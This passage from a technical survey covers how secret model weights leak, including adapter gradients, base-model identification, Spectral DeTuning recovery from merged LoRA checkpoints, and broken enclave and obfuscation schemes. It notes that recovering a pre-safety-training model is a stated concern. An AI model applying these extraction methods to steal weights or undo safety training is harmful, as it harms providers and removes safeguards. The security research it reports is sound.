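The gradient for $A$ contains $r$ combinations of the rows of $G$, and the gradient for $B$ contains $r$ combinations of the columns of $G$. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that only $B$ has a nonzero gradient at that point.

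For example, let the frozen matrix be the one from the section on exact recovery, and let $\alpha/r = 1$:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 1) gives the output (1, 2). Suppose the later layers send back the gradient (−6, 2) for that output. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} -6 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -6 & -6 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = G A^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} -18 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

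$W_0$ does not appear in this calculation. The frozen weights still affect the gradients, because earlier layers determine the input, and this layer and the later ones determine the gradient that comes back. But many different sets of weights can produce the same gradients. For example, a frozen matrix with rows (1, 0) and (3, −1) also turns (1, 1) into (1, 2), so it would produce the same gradients for this input.

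A trained adapter is roughly the sum of such projections. He and Fan give the approximation

$$\Delta W_T \approx -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t A_0^{\top} A_0$$

for the update after $T$ small steps of size $\eta$, where $A_0$ is the initial value of $A$. The adapter therefore records how the training data pushed against the base model, added up over the whole run. A client that receives only the finished adapter can't separate the steps.

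This record does leak something about the data. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated how many images were used to fine-tune an image generator from the sizes of the patterns in the adapter alone. For sets of one to six images, they were off by 0.36 images on average. But they first trained many adapters of their own on the same base model, so their method starts from a known base.

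One variant of LoRA puts part of the base model into the adapter. *PiSSA* (2024) uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest patterns in the original matrix, sets them as the adapter's starting values, and freezes the rest. A provider that trained this way and released the raw adapter would disclose an approximate copy of those patterns. For a matrix of width 4,096, a rank-16 adapter would cover the 16 patterns, out of 4,096, that contribute most to the matrix.

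### Identifying the base model

An adapter can't reproduce its base model, but it can show which one it was trained on. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) trained 168 adapters on seven public versions of the image model CLIP that share the same architecture, running each of eight tasks three times per version. To identify an adapter's base, they compared it with reference adapters from each candidate and chose the candidate whose adapters were most similar.

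The paper measured the similarity of two updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Pairs of adapters trained separately for the same task had an average cosine of 0.424 when they shared a base model and about 0.0002 when they did not.

Kawamoto and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetries in attention. Reordering the internal dimensions of an attention head, or flipping their signs, need not change what the model computes. Separately trained models can therefore arrange these dimensions in unrelated ways, and their adapters then point in unrelated directions even when trained on the same task.

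The method identified the correct base model for all 168 adapters. It also made no mistakes when the reference adapters came from other tasks, while methods that used only the sizes of the updates were right about a quarter of the time in that test. The method could also detect when the true base was not among the candidates.

The attacker needs reference adapters for every candidate, which it can easily train for public models but not for a secret one. Identification therefore mainly threatens a provider whose "secret" base is really a public model, because the attacker could then download the base instead of reconstructing it. The seven bases in the test were distinct public models, so the result doesn't show whether the method would still identify a public model that the provider had changed substantially.

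Often the client needs no such analysis, because the adapter's configuration file names the base model. That name doesn't always match other descriptions of the adapter. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes an adapter whose configuration file names Llama 3, while its public download page lists it as compatible with Llama 3.1.

### What adapter gradients could reveal

A client that receives gradients throughout training gets much more information than one that receives only the finished adapter. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024) describes a service in which the client sends the inputs, the adapter's current values and the gradient at the model's output, and the server returns the adapter's gradients. The client then updates the adapter itself. The paper is about whether the server can infer the client's labels.

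In other research on adapter gradients, the secret is also the client's data. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers training text from these gradients. *MineGrad* (2026) describes one in which the server plants a specially designed model to extract fine-tuning samples. Neither attack is meant to reconstruct a hidden base model.

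The algebra suggests that a client with this much control could learn quite a lot about the base. Suppose the client sets $B$ to zero, so that the adapter has no effect, and puts a single 1 in each row of $A$. The gradient for $B$ is then $r$ columns of $G$, scaled by the known factor $\alpha/r$. The client can collect all of $G$ by moving the 1s and repeating the request, which takes 256 requests for a matrix with 4,096 columns and an adapter of rank 16.

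If the input is a single token, $G$ is a column vector times a row vector, as in the example above. In that example, each row of $G$ is a multiple of (1, 1), the input to the hidden layer. The client can therefore recover the direction of an activation inside the provider's model, but not its length.

Two such activations could be enough to recover the weights between them. For a single token, the output of attention's value matrix goes directly into its output matrix. A client with adapters on both matrices could collect the inputs to each and solve for the value matrix as in the one-layer problem. Because the client wouldn't know the activations' lengths, it would need slightly more prompts than the matrix has columns, and it would recover the weights only up to one common factor.

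No one appears to have tried this attack, which would work only if the provider returned raw gradients, accepted arbitrary adapter values and put adapters on suitable matrices. A provider that updates the adapter on its own machines and never returns the gradients avoids the problem. But where a service does return them, the lack of a published attack is weak evidence that the base model is safe.

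Much of the work on protecting adapters assumes that the base model is public and only the adapter is secret. In *VeilTune* (2026), the attacker is a data owner who tries to copy a private adapter for an open-weight language model. *StolenLoRA* (2025) copies the behaviour of adapted image models by querying them. Neither paper directly addresses whether a base model can be kept hidden.

### Why two merged checkpoints aren't enough but three can be

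In symbols, a merged checkpoint is

$$W' = W + M, \qquad \operatorname{rank} M \le r$$

$M$ is the scaled product of $B$ and $A$. If the provider also releases the adapter, the client can calculate $M$ and subtract it from $W'$ to get the base. With only the checkpoint, the client can subtract any matrix of rank $r$ and get a possible base.

Several checkpoints from the same base narrow down what the base model's weights could be. In a simplified case, each update changes just one weight, and no two updates change the same one. If a weight is 3 in one checkpoint and 2 in another, the client can't tell which value is the original. If a third checkpoint also has 2, the original must be 2. Real updates change every weight in the matrix a little, but a similar argument works for the directions in which they change the matrix.

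First, here is a case with two checkpoints and updates of rank 1:

$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both of the following bases are consistent with what the client sees:

| Possible base | Update in checkpoint 1 | Update in checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ |
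| $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ |

All four updates have rank 1, since the rows of each are multiples of one row. There are infinitely many other solutions. For two unrelated updates of rank $r$, the possible bases form a family with $2r^2$ free numbers. At rank 16 that is only 512, compared with 16.8 million weights in the matrix, but the client still can't determine the base exactly.

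A third checkpoint normally removes this freedom. Call the updates $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$. The column space of an update is the set of all vectors that its columns can combine to form, and here it has $r$ dimensions. Suppose that the three column spaces are independent, so that no non-zero vector in one of them is a sum of vectors from the other two, and that the same holds for the row spaces. This requires

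$$3r \le \min(d, k)$$

because three independent spaces of $r$ dimensions need $3r$ dimensions in total. Now suppose that a wrong base, $W + E$, also fits all three checkpoints. The updates would then have to be $M_1 - E$, $M_2 - E$ and $M_3 - E$, each with rank at most $r$.

1. The difference $M_1 - M_2$ has rank $2r$, because the two updates are independent.
2. It is also the difference between $M_1 - E$ and $M_2 - E$. Two matrices of rank at most $r$ can differ by a matrix of rank $2r$ only if their columns stay within the column space of that difference. So the columns of $E$ must lie in the combined column space of $M_1$ and $M_2$.
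3. The same argument for the other two pairs places the columns of $E$ in the combined space of $M_1$ and $M_3$, and in that of $M_2$ and $M_3$.
4. Only the zero vector lies in all three combined spaces, so $E = 0$ and the base is unique.

The condition on $r$ is easy to meet. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns allows ranks up to 1,365, while the adapters in the experiments below have ranks of 8 to 64. Three updates with random directions would almost certainly be independent, but updates from real training may share directions, in which case three checkpoints may not be enough.

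### Spectral DeTuning

Horwitz and colleagues call their attack Spectral DeTuning. It takes $n$ merged checkpoints and looks for one shared matrix $W$ and $n$ low-rank updates that together reproduce them:

$$\min_{W,\, M_1, \dots, M_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert W_i' - (W + M_i) \big\rVert^2 \qquad \text{subject to } \operatorname{rank} M_i \le r$$

Solving for everything at once is difficult, but each half of the problem is easy if the other half is fixed. The attack therefore alternates:

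1. *Start.* It takes the average of the checkpoints as the first guess for $W$.
2. *M-step.* With $W$ fixed, it computes the singular value decomposition of each difference $W_i' - W$ and keeps the $r$ strongest patterns. These are the best estimate of $M_i$.
3. *W-step.* With the updates fixed, it subtracts each one from its checkpoint and averages the results to get a new $W$:

$$W = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (W_i' - M_i)$$

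4. It repeats the M-step and the W-step until the estimates settle.

Suppose the base is a 3-by-3 matrix of zeros and each of three checkpoints adds 3 to a different diagonal entry. The first guess at the base is the checkpoints' average, which has 1 in every diagonal entry and so is off by 1 in each. The first checkpoint minus this guess has diagonal entries 2, −1 and −1. The M-step keeps the 2 and drops the rest. Subtracting the 2 from the checkpoint's 3 leaves 1, and averaging that with the zeros from the other two checkpoints gives a new guess of 1/3 for that entry. Each later round divides the error by three again.

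The search can be slow and inaccurate at higher ranks, so Horwitz and colleagues added a rank scheduler. It starts with updates of rank 1 and doubles the permitted rank whenever progress stalls, until it reaches $r$. The attack finds the strongest patterns first and the weaker ones later. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, over 95 percent of the matrices reached a mean squared error of about $10^{-16}$ or better with the scheduler, compared with less than 40 percent without it.

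The attacker doesn't have to know the ranks of the updates. Subtracting one checkpoint from another cancels the base and leaves the difference between their updates, $M_i - M_j$, whose rank is at most $r_i + r_j$ and normally equals that sum. If the three differences between three checkpoints have ranks 24, 40 and 48, the updates must have ranks 8, 16 and 32. For larger collections, the attack uses linear programming to find the smallest ranks that fit all the differences. This gave the right ranks in all the hundreds of combinations that Horwitz and colleagues tried.

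The same subtraction shows whether the checkpoints share a base model. When Horwitz and colleagues added a checkpoint based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set based on version 1.5, its differences from the others had full rank, so the researchers could detect and remove it.

### Results on three models

Horwitz and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier (ViT), Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. They collected 15 fine-tuned versions of each and drew random subsets. The Stable Diffusion versions used adapters from Civitai, a public website for sharing them. For Mistral, they used two sets of 15, one after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and one after further training on preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones.

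The measure of success was the W-Error, the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference between recovered and true weights, averaged over the matrices. A W-Error of −16 corresponds to a typical difference of $10^{-8}$ per weight.

| Model | Rank | Checkpoints used | W-Error of one checkpoint | W-Error after recovery | Typical error per weight after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 16 | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
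| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 64 | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral-7B, preferences | 64 | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 | $9 \times 10^{-12}$ |

The recovered models behave almost exactly like the originals. On LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between images, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model's images scored 0.514 against the base model's, while the recovered model's scored 0.009. Averaging the five checkpoints gave 0.482, so nearly all of the improvement came from the alternating steps.

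The attack also takes little compute. It uses no data, never runs the model, and can process each matrix separately. On a cluster of desktop graphics cards (RTX 2080s), it recovered Mistral-7B in under five minutes.

This attack recovers weights exactly, which the attacks on split training in earlier sections did not do for any hidden part of a language model. But the attacker here started with far more information. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, and the adapters changed only the attention matrices. The other matrices, which contain more than four-fifths of Mistral-7B's weights, are identical in every checkpoint and in the base, so a client could read them from a single checkpoint.

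For a provider that wants to keep a capable model to itself, most of the harm therefore comes from releasing the first merged checkpoint. The attack matters more if the base has a property that the provider removed by fine-tuning. Horwitz and colleagues are thinking of safety training, where a company might publish only versions of a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, believing that no one can recover the version before that training. In 2024 they knew of no developer that had released several versions of a model aligned this way with LoRA.

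### When recovery gets harder

Algebraically, three checkpoints can be enough, but the attack used 5 to 12. Some of this gap probably comes from the search method. Horwitz and colleagues ran two series of ViT tests, varying the rank while keeping the number of checkpoints fixed. At rank 8, the typical error was about $10^{-8}$ in both series. At rank 32, it rose to 0.00002 in one and 0.004 in the other. The latter is close to the 0.005 difference between a fine-tuned ViT checkpoint and its base in the main test. ViT's matrices are 768 wide, so three independent updates of rank 32 would easily fit. Horwitz and colleagues expect better methods to need fewer checkpoints.

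Similar training data may also make the problem harder. The 15 Mistral versions in each set were each trained on a random 80 percent of the same dataset, so any two shared most of their examples. Kawamoto and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.424 between adapters with the same task and base, which shows how much such updates can overlap. If a direction appears in every update, the attack cannot separate it from the base. Updates from clients with unrelated tasks would make recovery easier, as the Stable Diffusion test with strangers' adapters suggests.

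In the extreme case, no number of checkpoints is enough. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, study clients whose updates all share the row space of one matrix $A$, so that $M_i = B_i A$. Then for any matrix $C$ of the right shape,

$$W + B_i A = (W + CA) + (B_i - C) A$$

Every checkpoint is equally consistent with a base of $W$ and a base of $W + CA$. He et al. also subtract checkpoints from one another to cancel an unknown base, but they use the differences to find the shared row space and improve the clients' models, not to recover the base.

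A provider could create this situation deliberately by freezing the same $A$ in all its fine-tuning jobs. But this would hide the base in only $r$ input directions per matrix, and the client would still know the rest. The client could also assume the updates are small and use the average checkpoint to approximate the base.

Rounding could also interfere with the attack. Errors as small as $10^{-11}$ are possible only if the merged weights keep many digits, and Horwitz and colleagues report no tests with coarser formats. Storing a weight of about 0.02 in BF16 can shift it by up to 0.00006. The typical change from supervised fine-tuning in their Mistral test was about 0.00005, so rounding could distort many of the updates. It wouldn't necessarily protect the base, though. If the base is also in BF16, a change smaller than half the spacing between neighbouring values disappears when the provider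 saves the checkpoint, so the checkpoint contains the original weight.

Horwitz and colleagues don't try to undo full fine-tuning, where the update can have any rank. They expect this to be the hardest case because the difference between two checkpoints no longer has a simple structure to exploit.

### Only released weights are at risk

Spectral DeTuning needs the weights of the merged checkpoints, so a client that can only send prompts to a tuned model can't use it, even if it orders many fine-tuning jobs. The attack therefore doesn't affect hosted services that keep the adapter and the merged model on their own machines. It also doesn't affect the provider's layers in split fine-tuning or the withheld layers in offsite tuning, as long as the provider never releases merged versions of them.

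If a service lets clients download merged models, a single client may be able to collect enough checkpoints to recover the base model by ordering several jobs with different data. Clients can also pool their checkpoints. The provider can't undo the exposure later because it can't recall downloaded files.

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024, though they suggested that changing the training might raise the number of checkpoints needed beyond what an attacker could collect. No later work seems to have lowered the number the attack needs. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that removes a low-rank part of the base model before release. It reports that Spectral DeTuning then fails to recover Stable Diffusion's weights, even as the attacker collects more adapters.

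## Which defences keep the weights hidden, and which have been broken?

Weights are safest when they never leave the provider's machines, but the provider must still limit what it sends back. If the model runs on someone else's machine, the provider can shield some layers in hardware or disguise the weights it leaves exposed. Researchers have broken well-known schemes of both kinds, in one case recovering a model exactly. Almost all of these tests were on finished models answering queries, not models in training. Running the whole computation in protected hardware blocks the same attacks, but secrecy then depends on the hardware.

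### Proof and survival

Some defences come with a proof of secrecy, while others have only survived every attack tried so far. The one-time pad has a proof. If the secret digit is 7, its owner adds a random digit, say 6, and publishes only the last digit of the sum, 3. An observer learns nothing about the secret from the 3, because each of the ten possible secrets would give 3 with exactly one of the ten equally likely random digits. More computing power doesn't help. But the proof holds only if the owner uses each random digit once. If the owner also uses the 6 to hide a second secret, 2, the observer sees 3 and 8 and can work out that the secrets differ by 5.

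A weaker kind of proof shows that anyone who broke the defence could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Some methods of computing on encrypted data have proofs of this kind, but *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) puts the slowdown from these methods at more than a hundredfold. Designers who want a usable language model have therefore turned to faster methods, most of which have no proofs.

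A defence's survival is stronger evidence of security when people have tried harder to break it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on models that run on users' own devices. About half of the defences aim to protect intellectual property such as weights, but only about a quarter of the attack papers try to steal it. Some of these defences may have survived because few people have attacked them.

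### Returning less information

A provider that computes on its own machines decides what the client receives. Earlier sections described three ways to make that material less useful to an attacker: a penalty on the layers the client holds, emulators compressed until they perform badly, and interfaces that return few log-probabilities. Only limiting log-probabilities has stopped a demonstrated attack on a commercial model.

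Sometimes a provider can prove that the client receives too little information to recover the weights exactly, by counting bits as for the losses that hosted services report. If each answer is one of ten labels, 100,000 answers contain at most about 330,000 bits, while a million random 16-bit weights take 16 million bits, so no method can recover those weights exactly from the answers.

This proof applies less widely than it seems to. An attacker who has a public model similar to the hidden one needs far fewer bits, because only the differences are unknown. Building a surrogate takes even fewer. The proof gives the provider no protection in a U-shaped split, where a client can collect more numbers than there are hidden weights.

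### Shielding some of the layers

The remaining defences are meant to protect models on machines the provider doesn't control, such as a client's phone or a rented server. They rely on an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. Enclaves in ordinary processors have little memory and can be up to 50 times slower than a graphics processor, so many designers put only part of the model in the enclave and leave the rest on the graphics processor, where the owner can read it.

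The attacker is in a similar position to a client in split fine-tuning, with the enclave in the provider's role. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five such schemes on image classifiers. The attacker started with a public model of the same design, replaced its layers with the victim's exposed layers, and trained the result on images labelled by the victim. This set of images was less than 1 percent of the size of the victim's training data.

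The table gives the surrogate's accuracy in percent for the network ResNet-18. The last column compares the surrogate's accuracy with the accuracy the same attacker achieves when the whole model is in the enclave, averaged over three networks and four datasets.

| Scheme | Kept in the enclave | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.91 | 81.63 | 4.28 |
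| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 87.55 | 70.11 | 3.92 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 93.94 | 78.01 | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | ReLU layers and the largest 1% of weights | 89.92 | 74.84 | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; the others rescaled | 92.61 | 79.28 | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers; the other layers disguised | 91.58 | 78.51 | 4.28 |
| TEESlice | Small private add-ons and ReLU layers | 31.40 | 10.90 | 1.23 |
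| Full protection | Everything | 19.88 | 15.41 | 1.00 |

The first five schemes offer little protection. DarkneTZ hides one layer, which the attacker can retrain with fewer than 500 labelled images. With full protection, the same public model and amount of data gave the attacker only 19.88 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so access to the exposed layers added about 68 points.

Partial shielding fails here because each victim began as a public model, and its owner then trained all of its layers on private data. That training changed every layer a little, so the exposed layers contain much of what the private data added, and the public versions of the hidden layers are close enough to replace them.

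Hiding more layers usually works only if the provider hides nearly everything. For the four schemes that let the provider choose how much to shield, Zhang and colleagues increased the shielded share until the attack did about as badly as against full protection. In 35 of the 48 combinations of scheme, network and dataset, the enclave had to run the entire model. The exceptions followed no clear pattern. When the enclave ran the last layers of AlexNet, an older image network, it had to do all the computation for CIFAR-10 but only 39 percent for STL10, another set of photographs. A provider would therefore have to attack its own model to find out how much to hide.

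### Separating the private part before training

Zhang and colleagues propose choosing which parts of a model will be private before training on any private data. Their scheme, TEESlice, keeps a public model frozen and adds small trainable connections, called slices, between its layers. Only the slices learn from the private data. The provider then removes the least important slices, as long as accuracy stays within about 1 percent of the original model's. The enclave runs the remaining slices, and the graphics processor does most of the public model's computation.

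An attacker who reads the exposed weights learns nothing private, because anyone could have downloaded them. The enclave also uses a one-time pad to hide the activations it sends out. The private part took about 5 percent of the computation on average. In tests with between 50 and 30,000 labelled images, exposing the public part made no statistically significant difference to the attack. On three language tasks with the model BART, the attacker's surrogate models averaged 55.5 percent accuracy with this defence, compared with 56.1 percent under full protection and 81.5 percent under none.

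This is a better argument than the lack of a successful attack so far, since the exposed weights don't depend on the secret. But the defence protects only what the provider added to a public model. A company that wants to hide a base model it trained from scratch has no public part to put outside the enclave. The tests also rely on users seeing only the winning label, whereas a language model has to return text and a fine-tuning client may need losses or gradients. Zhang and colleagues suggest using LoRA adapters as the private slices of large language models, but did not test this.

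### ObfuscaTune: rotating the weights

Some schemes disguise the provider's own weights before sending them out of the enclave. *ObfuscaTune* does this for both fine-tuning and inference. Its three parties are the model's owner, the data's owner and a cloud company that supplies the computers. The attacker is the cloud company, which does its work correctly but tries to learn what it can about the model and the data.

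For a weight matrix $W$, the enclave chooses a random invertible matrix $R$ and sends $R^{-1}W$ to an ordinary graphics processor. It also multiplies the activations $X$ by $R$ before sending them out. The two disguises cancel:

$$(XR)(R^{-1}W) = XW$$

For example, take the matrix $W$ from earlier sections and let $R$ be a quarter turn:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-1}W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

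The activation (1, 1) leaves the enclave as (−1, 1). The graphics processor multiplies this by the disguised matrix and gets (3, 0), the same as (1, 1) multiplied by $W$.

The attention and feed-forward matrices leave the enclave in this form. The input, output and normalisation layers stay inside, along with the non-linear steps that would not work on disguised numbers. About 5 percent of GPT2-XL's parameters stay in the enclave. The client trains only LoRA adapters, which start from random values outside the enclave.

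#### Why the random matrices are rotations

In exact arithmetic any invertible $R$ would do, but computers round. A matrix's condition number measures how unevenly it stretches vectors:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{\max_x \lVert Rx\rVert / \lVert x\rVert}{\min_x \lVert Rx\rVert / \lVert x\rVert}$$

If $R$ stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves another unchanged, $\kappa$ is 100. Undoing the disguise can then make the relative rounding error up to 100 times larger. This happens in every layer of a deep model. The table shows the accuracy of GPT2-Small on WebQuestions, a question-answering test, after fine-tuning under disguises with different condition numbers. Without a disguise, the model scored 16.0 percent.

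| Condition number | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 160 | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 16.8 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

*ObfuscaTune* therefore uses only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. Their condition number is 1, the lowest possible. With these matrices, all four GPT-2 models performed about as well as they did without protection.

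But a rotation preserves every length and angle. In the example, the columns of $W$ are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and the disguised columns are (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). In both cases the lengths are $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt2$, and the dot product is −1. In general,

$$(R^{-1}W)^{\top}(R^{-1}W) = W^{\top}W$$

so an attacker can compute all the dot products between the columns of the secret matrix. Belikov and Fedotov point out the same leak when rotations disguise activations. Other invertible matrices would hide the dot products, but they make rounding errors worse, so accuracy favours the disguise that leaks more.

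The attacker also has less to recover than the number of weights suggests. In GPT2-XL, one rotation disguises three attention matrices that total 7.68 million weights. The rotation is determined by about 1.28 million independent numbers, which are all the attacker still lacks for those three matrices.

#### What the security argument leaves open

*ObfuscaTune* argues that the weights are secure because the attacker has four equations for five unknowns (the activations and four weight matrices), which leaves infinitely many solutions. Those equations do have infinitely many solutions, but that doesn't prove the weights stay secret. An attacker may have other information, such as a related public model, or may settle for a different solution that works just as well as the original weights.

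The argument also assumes that nobody can read the enclave's contents and that only the data's owner can log in and submit text, so the cloud company can watch the computation but can't choose the inputs. If a client ran the scheme on its own computers, it could do both, and this protection would disappear. The experiments used a second graphics processor in place of a real enclave, and nobody tried to recover the disguised weights.

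*ObfuscaTune* also replaces its random matrices regularly, for example every hour, to stop an attacker from identifying words by how often they appear. This adds little protection for frozen weights, because two disguised copies of the same matrix are rotations of each other, and an attacker who has both can calculate the rotation.

*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives some idea of how a public model would help an attacker. In its experiment, the weights also carry secret rotations, and the attacker knows the original model. The attacker can compare products of weight matrices in which some of the rotations cancel, estimate the remaining rotations, and use them to recover a user's text. The attack does hardly better than chance once the disguised model has been fine-tuned away from the original. This is encouraging for a provider whose model has no closely related public model, but the result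 covers only one attack method, and the experiment measured recovery of text, not of weights.

### Shuffling, scaling and partial masks

Much of the work on disguised weights concerns language models that run on users' own devices. Adding a fresh random number to every weight would hide the matrix well, but the enclave would need as much computation to remove the effect from the results as to do the original multiplication. Designers therefore use disguises that take little computation to undo. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven published schemes use only four such disguises, alone or in combination.

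| Disguise | What it does | What it leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffles the columns of the weight matrix | Every column, in an unknown order |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Every column's direction |
| Sparse mask | Changes a small share of the entries | Nearly all the entries |
| Low-rank mask | Adds changes confined to a few shared directions | Everything perpendicular to those directions |

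Any combination of the four has the form

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

with $S$ for the sparse mask, $L$ for the low-rank mask, $D$ for the scaling and $\Pi$ for the permutation. The weakness is that each disguised column still comes from a single original column, whose direction mostly survives.

The low-rank mask leaves some relationships between entries intact, even though it looks the most thorough because it can change every one. For example, if it only adds multiples of (1, 1), the column (5, 2) might become (9, 6) or (2, −1), but the difference between its entries is always 3. A real column has hundreds or thousands of entries, so a mask with only a few directions leaves most of its information untouched.

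Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, removes the low-rank mask by comparing several disguised copies of the same weights. It then matches the columns with those of the public model that the victim was fine-tuned from, and repairs the remaining errors by training on a labelled set, at most 1 percent of the original training data. They tested it on BERT-Base, the image model ViT-Base, and two language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The accuracies below are averages over ten combinations of model and task.

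| What the attacker starts from | Surrogate's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Public model only | 62.51 |
| Disguised weights, used as they are | 39.69 |
| Weights recovered from all four disguises combined | 89.97 |
| The victim's actual weights | 91.11 |

A thief who doesn't know how to undo the disguise is worse off using the disguised weights than having no weights at all, which may explain why such schemes looked safe. After the attack, the thief's model scores within about a point of the real one. In separate tests against five published schemes, its average score ranged from 90.3 to 90.6 percent.

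Changing the secret keys frequently can make a scheme less secure. Schemes refresh their keys to limit what an attacker can learn about any one of them, but each refresh also gives the attacker another disguised copy of the weights to compare. Even without the public model, this comparison would reveal the original columns, except for their order, their scale and the sparse changes. The attacker would not yet have a working model, but the weights would be much less protected than the designers intended.

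As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose mixing the columns with one another, and the rows with one another, so that no disguised column comes from just one original. Collapse then averaged 62.23 percent, about what the attacker gets from the public model alone. On a sentiment task, however, the surrogate of Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 66.94 percent, compared with 51.17 percent without the disguised weights. Zhou and colleagues did not adapt the original attack to the new disguise, and they don't claim general security.

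### A proof that did not hold

ArrowCloak, one of the schemes that Collapse defeats, appeared to have more than survival behind it. Its designers published it in 2025 after breaking several earlier disguises. It rescales each column $w_i$, adds a multiple of one secret direction $v$ shared by the whole matrix, and shuffles the results:

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

Their own earlier attack did little better against it than against a fully hidden model. They also argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. The task in that problem is to find a secret vector from many equations that are each slightly wrong.

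Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that this argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. The designers showed only that breaking ArrowCloak can be written as a similar problem. That doesn't make it hard, just as adding two numbers doesn't become hard when written as a system of equations. The rounding in the argument also puts the two sides of the equation on different scales. And the security of Learning with Errors relies on independent random numbers, whereas ArrowCloak's numbers all depend on the same trained weights.

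Liu and colleagues also built an attack, because a faulty proof alone doesn't show that a defence can be broken. The attack estimates the shared direction, removes it and matches what is left of each column with the public model. It requires no training data or queries to the victim. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched at least 99.92 percent of the columns correctly. The recovered versions of ViT-B/16, BERT-base and GPT-2 agreed with the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 percent of test inputs.

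Using more mask directions gives partial protection. On a two-class sentiment task with BERT-base, agreement fell from 95.53 percent with 64 directions to 48.05 percent with 512, which is no better than guessing. But the attack still matched 99.98 percent of the columns, so a better way of repairing them might recover the model. More directions also mean more work for the enclave, which the designers were trying to avoid.

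### Precomputed noise

The attacks on masks work best when the victim is a fine-tuned public model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a weakness that doesn't depend on any public model, in a design based on TransLinkGuard. TransLinkGuard locks a model by shuffling its weights into a secret order. The enclave has to put the activations in the matching order before it sends them out, and it first adds random noise to hide that order from observers.

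The noise could act as a one-time pad if it were fresh each time. But the enclave must later subtract the noise's effect from the result, and calculating that effect for new noise means multiplying the noise by the full weight matrix. Saini and colleagues found that a protected LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce the first token of an answer with fresh noise, compared with 3.6 seconds when the enclave prepared its noise in advance.

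The faster design stores a small number of secret noise vectors, such as ten, together with their effects, and mixes them in new random proportions for each message. All the mixtures lie in the same ten-dimensional space, while the activations they are meant to hide have 14,336 dimensions. An attacker who collects enough messages can identify that space and discard the part of each message that lies in it. The attacker can then recover the secret order from what remains, and with it the original weights.

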